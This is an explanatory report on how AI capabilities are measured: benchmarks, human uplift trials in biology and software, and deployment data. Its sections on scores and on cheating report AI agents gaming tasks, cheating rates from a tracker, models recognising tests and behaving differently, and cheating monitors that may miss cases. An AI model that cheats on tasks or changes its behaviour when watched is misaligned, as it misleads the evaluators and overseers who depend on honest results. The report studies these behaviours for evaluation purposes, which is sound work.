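### Why a score is often a lower bound

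A genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the tester chose the wrong tools, wrote a poor prompt or set too small a budget. Evaluators call this problem under-elicitation. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning benchmark, with the standard testing software, and had a nearly perfect score with a custom adapter (Buntz, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, 2026). The standard score is better for comparing models from different developers, but the higher score matters more for judging risk, because a determined user will also build custom tools.

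Better tools do not always raise scores. A comment on the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that METR tried Codex and Claude Code, the coding tools of OpenAI and Anthropic, and found no significant difference from its own software. Evaluators can't know how much a tool would raise a score until they try it, and they usually have days or weeks to do so.

Scores also depend on how much computing the model is allowed to use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures time horizons for cybersecurity tasks. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with an estimate of eight months the previous November. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI as saying that the newer estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million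 tokens. AISI has allowed up to 100 million tokens in tests on simulated company networks, and the measured horizon could well be longer with that limit.

Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Of the benchmarks that Epoch AI compiled, Cybench uses the average success rate of a single attempt, Anthropic's test on financial contracts counts a success if any of eight attempts works, and OpenAI's simulated networks allow 16. A model with an independent 20% chance on each attempt would score 20% under the first rule, 83% under the second and 97% under the third. The single-attempt rate suits someone who has only one chance, but an attacker who can easily retry has a chance of success closer to 97%.

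Sometimes a score of 100% is impossible. ExploitGym asks models to exploit 898 known software flaws, but estimates that only 60% to 70% of them can be exploited in the way the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as a perfect score. On that scale, a raw score of 60% is close to the maximum, though a reader who sees only the raw score might think the model has plenty of room to improve.

### When a score overstates usefulness

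A model can get a high score by finding answers instead of working them out. The US standards agency NIST calls one form of this "solution contamination", in which an agent uses information that would not be available in the situation the test imitates. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug might find the fix online. NIST had people confirm each case it reported, but warns that its search may have missed others.

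A model's score can depend heavily on whether cheating counts as success or failure. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to the technology news site eWeek (July 2026). Neither figure is a reliable measure of skill. The lower one may be too low, because the model might have been able to complete some of those tasks without cheating, and the higher one is far outside the range that METR trusts. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges.

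Scores on tidy tasks also overstate how well models would do at real work. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear measure of success, and the people it times know nothing about the project beforehand. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the code might need much less time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in METR's original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which most resembled real work. That figure dates from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models.

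Automatic grading can also overstate what models can do. SWE-bench asks models to fix real software bugs and runs automated tests on the results. Human maintainers rejected half of the fixes that passed, because of poor code quality or broken conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). METR likewise found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged all of their work, not just the part that a program could check.

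OpenAI's own staff see a similar gap. Its November 2026 post *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. If those tasks were like METR's, that would imply a 50% horizon of around three hours, compared with a working week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's suite. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways, so the ratio can't be used to convert one horizon into the other, but it is a good reason not to treat a week on METR's suite as equivalent to a week of anyone's job.

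### What benchmarks measure, and work that no program can grade

A benchmark can measure something real without measuring what its name suggests. Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity. Fithian proposes checking for it with diagnostic plots that compare how difficult tasks are for people and for AI systems. By that check, the time a task takes people is a poor measure of difficulty between two and 30 minutes and a better one elsewhere. Epoch AI's index of cyber capability has a similar limit, because most of its about fifteen benchmarks measure how well a model exploits software flaws and only one focuses explicitly on defence. The problem also arises in biology, where answering questions about laboratory work is not the same as doing it.

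One direct check is to give models the work that people want done. Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the six included the two models at the top of the ECI. A model can rank above others on the index without being good enough to replace a member of staff. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), about a British government project that searched public code for flaws, warns that in cybersecurity, too, a high benchmark score does not guarantee that a model will find and fix real vulnerabilities.

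METR has begun testing work that needs human graders. It asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The graded scale shows a good deal of progress that a count of useful designs would have missed.

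Models also fell short of people at rating philosophical arguments. METR (2026) included such arguments in its September tests of Opus 5.5. Human graders are slow and disagree with one another, so these tests use fewer tasks and have wider margins of error than automatically graded ones. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) made two judgements, which a reader can accept or dispute independently. It called the model a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, "on verifiable tasks". It also said, with stated uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

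### Three results on hacking and cheating

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many benchmarks. Epoch AI considered finding and exploiting flaws separately. For exploiting known flaws, it combined the benchmarks into a cyber version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

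The sceptics were relying on real data. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that performed about as well as GPT-5.5. On several benchmarks, scores were already so close to the maximum that the stronger April version could not score much higher. Its advantage was visible on newer, harder tests.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear, because the benchmarks of that skill were already near their maximum scores. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In the heavily audited curl code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. That is weak evidence against the model, since earlier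 tools may have left little to find. Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploitation was real and the gain in discovery uncertain. Assessing the two skills separately was more useful to companies than a verdict of "hype" or "breakthrough", because it gave them reason to expect less time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack that uses it.

AISI's simulated networks test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step exercise that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI reports that Mythos Preview finished the exercise in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps also reflects how far the failed attempts got, which the success rate does not. GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the exercise. The Decoder's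 *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the network had no active defences.

By December, newer models had beaten a much harder network. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that both models took over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. AISI believes the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which OpenAI reserves for models that can attack hardened systems without human intervention.

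The test conditions limit what we can conclude from this result. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, so it measured what they can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. Nobody was defending the network, and a real security team might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, so we don't know how often they would succeed without it. Success in "every completed run" is also hard to interpret without the number of runs, since ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. The result is still substantial. It is fair to say that these models can reliably take over a hardened but undefended network from a favourable starting point, for less than the price of a day's consultancy.

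Gray Swan, a security company, measures how often AI agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) covers 25 scenarios and reports rates from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Saying only that all five models cheat would leave out that the highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest.

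The small gaps are less reliable than the large ones. If every scenario counts equally, each is worth four percentage points, so a single scenario could account for the whole difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. An overall rate of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats in a fifth of its runs of one scenario and never in the others. Undetected cheating is another source of error. AISI uses a language model to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

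The rates also don't carry over to other work. The 34% rate that peralice found for Fable 5.2 on one task is about eight times the model's average across Gray Swan's scenarios. A company choosing between models would do better to measure cheating on its own tasks, and could use the tracker to decide which models to try first.

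## Randomised trials with human users

A benchmark score describes a model working alone, but many risks and benefits of AI depend on what people can do with its help. Measuring this uplift requires a control group without AI. In a 2025 laboratory trial, 69% of novices with access to AI learned to keep a culture of human cells alive, compared with 55% of novices who had only the internet. The uplift is the difference of about 14 percentage points, not the full 69%, and chance may explain some of it.

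Researchers can measure the effect of AI more reliably by assigning access at random than by comparing people who choose to use it with people who don't, because keen users may also be more skilled or motivated. With random assignment, the groups differ in other respects only by chance, and researchers can calculate how large a gap chance could produce. A novice without AI still has search engines, textbooks and video tutorials, so withholding these from the control group would make AI look more useful than it is.

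### Active Site's laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial with the cell cultures, the largest of its kind. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked without instruction on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-six of them were randomly assigned to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

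Active Site registered its main measure of success in advance: completing all three core tasks. Five people did so with the internet alone (6.6%) and four with AI (5.2%). The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet-only group's is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI either cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them.

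The interval is this wide because so few people succeeded. If a out of n people succeed in one group and b out of m in the other, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about

√(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m).

When successes are rare, 1/a and 1/b are much larger than the other terms, so precision depends more on the number of successes than on the number of participants. With four and five successes, the 95% interval runs from the estimate divided by about 3.6 to the estimate multiplied by about 3.6. Active Site had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, or about 14 and 31 successes, which would have reduced that factor to 1.7. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the low success rate the control group actually had, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

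### Why "no significant effect" and "probably a modest benefit" are both right

The AI group did better on most of the other measurements. Its members succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

They fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together, so that the results on each task informed the estimates for the others. The model estimates a 1.42-fold uplift on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For completing the three core tasks, it estimates a ratio of 1.32, even though the raw ratio was 0.79, because there were only nine successes and the other results outweighed them.

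The significance test shows that luck could easily have produced the difference in completion rates, but it doesn't show that AI has no effect. The Bayesian model estimates how likely each size of effect is. It puts most of the probability on a modest improvement, and gives about one chance in seven that AI did nothing or made things worse. This result is more useful for someone assessing biological risk, because it also makes a tripling unlikely. But it is less secure, because Hong and colleagues turned to this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and because it assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to help estimate the effect on another.

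### Forecasts made before the result

While the trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks. The median forecasts were:

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The remaining 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The superforecasters came closest to the results, but the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices could do the work at all, but they were closer than the superforecasters on the relative effect of AI. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third,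 which is almost exactly the pooled estimate of 1.32, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double the rate.

Without these forecasts, people could easily have said afterwards that everyone knew a chatbot couldn't teach laboratory work. The forecasts also make the result more informative, because the trial was too small to tell whether AI doubles a novice's chances but large enough to reject the median forecast of 27% for the AI group. If that had been the true success rate, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been about 0.4%. The median forecast of 12% for the control group fits the result much better, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes among 76 people about 9% of the time. The forecasters' clearest mistake was to overestimate how often novices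 with AI would succeed.

In a trial with five tasks, several measures and more than one way of counting participants, researchers can often find some comparison that favours AI. For example, in Active Site's trial, the difference in cell culture narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) but was significant among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (P = 0.025). Active Site had registered a different main outcome beforehand, so readers know to treat the second result as a hint instead of the trial's finding.

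Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept theirs the same and nine raised theirs. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is consistent with their view that even a fivefold uplift would only about double the risk. Their estimates also moved closer together, but the trial may not be the only cause, because they had also seen one another's forecasts. They now expected 7% of an AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. A repeat would show whether they had revised their expectations too far.

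### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) came out in the same month as Active Site's results and found a much larger effect. In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult computer-based biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also scored higher than experts working without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

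The study's design was weaker than Active Site's. The researchers randomly assigned only the 47 participants with scientific or technical backgrounds. The other ten alternated between working with AI and without it. Alternating controls for differences in ability, but participants might use what they learned from the AI in their next task without it, which would make the measured uplift too small. Participants also knew when they had AI, and may have tried harder or expected to do better.

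The difference in tasks is a more likely reason for the gap between the two studies. On a written question, a novice can submit the model's answer. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so some people must have ignored good answers or changed them for the worse. In a laboratory, a novice has to describe the problem, recognise bad advice and do the work by hand. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model.

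Bad advice was a larger part of the problem than the first analysis suggested. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) went back to the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks to examine how people chose materials for one core task, a step that requires computer analysis but no manual skill. The original coding had counted 56 people as choosing correctly because the right items were among those they requested. Their notebooks showed that only 33 had used the right combination, and only 29 of those had also used a suitable method. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the manual stage could have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%), rather than 12 in 56 (21%).

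Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled these novices, so a new trial might well find more uplift. The 41% is still an optimistic estimate for everyone else, because the 29 people who made the right choices may also have been the most able. It describes only the AI group, and uplift depends on how the control group would do at the same stage.

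### Experienced software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the best-known trial of AI at work, found that AI slowed developers down. The trial, conducted for METR, studied 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. The list came first because AI might otherwise have changed which tasks they chose or led them to split the work into smaller pieces.

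The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

This trial is no longer a guide to how AI affects developers' work. The participants mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, and they knew their own code so well that AI helped them less than it would help a newcomer. The finding about perception is more likely to still hold, because the developers misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points even after weeks of experience. This is a good reason to be cautious about self-reported gains, such as the threefold increase in speed reported by the median respondent in a survey of 349 technical workers (METR,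 2026).

In August 2025, METR started a larger trial with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) reported in February that these data are unreliable for estimating the size of the effect and probably understate it.

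Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Such choices can hide a large effect. Suppose ten tasks would take equally long by hand, and AI cuts the time by 90% on three of them and makes no difference to the rest. If developers hold back those three, the trial will show no saving, although AI cuts the total time for all ten by 27%.

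METR has since tried a design that doesn't ask anyone to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot trial in which participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Since everyone did the same task, nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best. However, the trial covered only one task, and it compared the two models only with each other, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

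### Breast cancer screening

Claims about AI's benefits need control groups as much as claims about its dangers do. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women compared mammogram readings by radiologists with AI support to readings by two radiologists without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload (ecancer, January 2026).

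The effect on women's health is less certain. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which the screening had missed, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. These cancers are so rare that even a trial of this size measures their rate imprecisely. The result is therefore weak evidence of a benefit rather than evidence of no benefit.

The percentages imply that ordinary screening found about 282 cancers for every 100 it missed. In a group of the same size, screening with AI would find about 363 and miss 88. That is 81 more cancers found, but only 12 fewer appearing between screenings. A later screening might have caught some of the other 69, and finding them sooner could still help. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those would do more harm than good. Judging by this trial, AI clearly improves detection and probably reduces the number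 of missed cancers somewhat, but it has not yet been shown to save lives.

### Limits of the trials

Trials take so long that their results often describe old models. Two of the companies whose models Active Site was testing released new ones during the eight-week trial, and the project took a team of four more than a year. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to check the faster tests that developers run before each release. The author puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, between the estimated costs of two leading biology benchmarks, and considers the need for skilled staff a greater obstacle than money. Under this proposal, a trial might reveal a danger only after the model's release. The developer could then strengthen the safeguards on a model it runs itself, but could not recall one that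 people had already downloaded.

Small samples are the most straightforward problem to fix, but larger trials are expensive. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the control group's 6.6% success rate at the usual 5% significance level.

The volunteers may also differ from the people whose behaviour matters. Active Site's participants could not study at home or ask other people for help, and most had no reason to persist for longer than eight weeks. A determined attacker could do all three, so the trial might understate the danger. But it might also overstate the danger, because Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Experts may be closer than novices to being able to cause serious harm, but they are harder to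 recruit for trials. Success is also harder to define when the task is new research instead of an established procedure.

Some effects only appear when whole organisations use AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examined 300 million records of work at 718 companies that had adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the companies' software output did not rise by as much. When developers used AI agents, their colleagues took longer to review the code, left more comments and asked for more revisions. This was not a randomised trial, so the companies' reasons for adopting AI when they did could affect the comparison. But a trial that measures only how quickly individual developers finish their tasks would miss the extra time that their reviewers spend.

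## Evidence from AI systems already in use

Records of actual use, unlike trials with volunteers, can show what happens when hundreds of millions of people use an AI system for their own purposes. Real users make requests that no tester would think of, they lose something if the answer is wrong, and there are enough of them for rare faults to appear. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) put ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at about 18 billion messages a week.

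Records of AI systems in use have four weaknesses. People often count failures without counting uses, so the failure rate can't be calculated. Companies and journalists choose what to report. People who adopt AI differ from people who don't, and nobody has randomly assigned them to use it or not. The records also take time to build up, and the system may change in the meantime.

### Driverless cars

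The evidence on driverless cars largely avoids the first two weaknesses. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, also publishes how many miles its cars have driven with nobody at the wheel, so anyone can calculate its crash rate per mile.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars with human benchmarks in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. The cars drove those miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through the end of January 2025. They had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death than the human benchmark for the same distance. Injury-causing crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96%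 less common (95% interval, 87% to 99%). The cars' crash rate was not significantly higher than the benchmark for any of the 11 crash types examined.

The result depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. A national average would include motorways and country roads that Waymo's taxis did not serve, so Kusano and colleagues used crash rates for similar roads in the same cities. They also allowed for crashes that human drivers never report. The regulator estimates that police records miss about 32% of injury crashes, so the true human rate is about 1.47 times the recorded one. This correction matters but does not reverse the conclusion, because a fleet with 80% fewer injury crashes than the corrected baseline would still have 71% fewer than the uncorrected one.

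Insurance claims give a second baseline. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covers 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. They had two bodily injury claims, 92% fewer than the about 26 expected from average human drivers, and 90% fewer than expected from people driving the newest cars, which have more safety features.

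Deaths are much harder to compare. At the human rate that RAND used, about 0.6 deaths would be expected over 56.7 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 54% chance of having none. The theoretical requirement of 275 million miles assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. With so few deaths, the result also depends heavily on which ones are counted. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a man in one of the other vehicles. A comparison would include that death unless it were limited to crashes the driverless car caused.

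These numbers took years to collect. The period that Kusano and colleagues studied ended more than four years after Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020. The numbers cover only one company's cars, in places the company chose. They are strong evidence that those cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets, but weak evidence about another company's cars or about Waymo's in heavy snow.

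### Incident databases

Chatbots have no standard measure of use, like miles driven for cars, against which to compare their failures. The main public record of those failures is the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI systems of all kinds, mostly from the news. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* reported 233 new incidents for 2024, 56% more than the year before.

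The rise doesn't show whether AI became more dangerous to use. If the use of AI doubled in that year, incidents per use fell by 22%; if it grew by a quarter, they rose by 25%. Nobody has a reliable figure for total use, because the database covers everything from faked videos to driverless cars. The count may also have risen because journalists became more interested in AI failures. A flat count wouldn't be reassuring either, since some harms never become news. For example, a job applicant rejected by a faulty screening tool will seldom learn why.

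Incident records are better at showing that something can happen than at showing how often it does. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot on its website had misinformed about bereavement fares. That case shows that a company can be liable for its chatbot's mistakes, but not how often chatbots misinform customers. It is also reasonable to investigate when the number of recorded incidents rises, especially if many of the new ones are of the same kind.

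### Usage data from AI companies

AI companies have the missing denominators and publish some of them. According to Physics World, OpenAI reported almost 8.4 million ChatGPT messages a week on advanced topics in science and mathematics, nearly 50% more than a year earlier. Chatterji and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, found that daily messages of all kinds rose from about 450 million in June 2024 to 2.6 billion in June 2025. If the two periods are roughly comparable, messages on advanced science and mathematics became a much smaller share of the total.

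Usage data are most reliable as evidence of what people use AI for. In June 2025, 73% of the ChatGPT messages that Chatterji and colleagues studied were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier, so studies of offices miss most of what people do with ChatGPT. But the sample included only consumer accounts, not the subscriptions that businesses buy. Message counts also don't measure whether the answers were right or saved anyone time.

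### Jobs and pay

Studies of employment can use payroll and tax records, which are much more complete than incident reports. The main difficulty is finding a fair comparison. Two well-known studies from 2025 made different comparisons and reached different results.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that, from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. It found no effect on either, with confidence intervals that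 rule out average effects larger than 1%.

The American study sorts workers by occupation and age and has no data on who used AI. It compares workers within the same firm, which controls for anything that affected the whole firm equally. But its results could still reflect a cause other than AI if that cause hit young people in exposed occupations hardest. The Danish study has data on who used chatbots and compares their pay and hours with other people's, before and after chatbots arrived. It is less suited to detecting effects on graduates who never got a job.

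Both results could be correct. If workers aged 22 to 25 made up 8% of an occupation, a 13% fall in their employment would reduce the total by only about 1%, which could easily go unnoticed in an average over all ages. The Danish surveys also ended in 2024, before AI agents were widely used, so their finding of no effect is weak evidence about effects in 2026.

### Self-reports and measurements

When researchers can't observe an effect directly, they often ask people about it. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., September 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who estimated on average that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Software developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, so the scientists' estimate could also be far off.

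The survey's question about backlogs may be more informative. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing. If so, the seven-hour figure could be accurate without a proportionate increase in finished science.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used publication records instead. It found that scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and that AI narrowed the range of topics scientists studied by about 5%. Publication records don't depend on anyone's memory, but the scientists were not randomly assigned to use AI, and those who took it up early may have been more productive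 already.

Staff surveys inside AI companies have the same problems as surveys of scientists. In February 2026, Anthropic cited a survey of its own staff as evidence that its models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because better evidence had since appeared, including METR's own tests of the model.

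Records of completed work are better evidence than opinions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the unaided success rate of the company's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to an estimated 46% in October. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. This breakdown is more useful than the average to a manager deciding which work to give the agents.

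The agents probably improved on at least some types of work. Researchers giving them more of the easy work could also raise the overall rate, but that is unlikely to explain the whole change. Even if the agents had done only the hardest type of work in March, October's rates would have produced an overall rate of 25%, slightly more than the actual 23%. Because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, the 46% applies to those tasks and may not hold for the rest of their work.

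OpenAI's earlier figures, from September, had other gaps. The Rundown AI notes that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, and that the success charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If a fifth of all tasks were uncertain and half of the others succeeded, the charts would show a 50% success rate, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments each in August than in any month since its records began in January 2025, but they also had more computing power, so agents may not account for the whole increase.

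Spending is even less informative about results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest users run up $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents. This shows how much the company values the agents, but not how much faster its research is going.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Whether AI is speeding up AI research is one of the most important of these questions, but most of the relevant records are private. In 2026, Anthropic let METR examine some of its records, an arrangement described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Mowshowitz, METR also saw measurements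 from several stages of training and forecasts of a future model's results.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact anything that was not already public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR had no access to the unreleased models and did not ask for it. METR did learn when each model became available to most employees. This date matters because a model can help build its successor for months before the public hears of it, and the public may never hear of it.

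METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen from March 2024 until then. The answer depends on how the analyst does the comparison:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
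| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The second row reflects changes to the analysis itself, such as assuming a different spread of task difficulty. METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR has two possible explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. The period before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would exaggerate the later acceleration.

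Mowshowitz explains that the scores of public models alone could reflect a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, followed by a return to the old pace. The scores of newer, unreleased models make a lasting change in pace more plausible.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors besides AI played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

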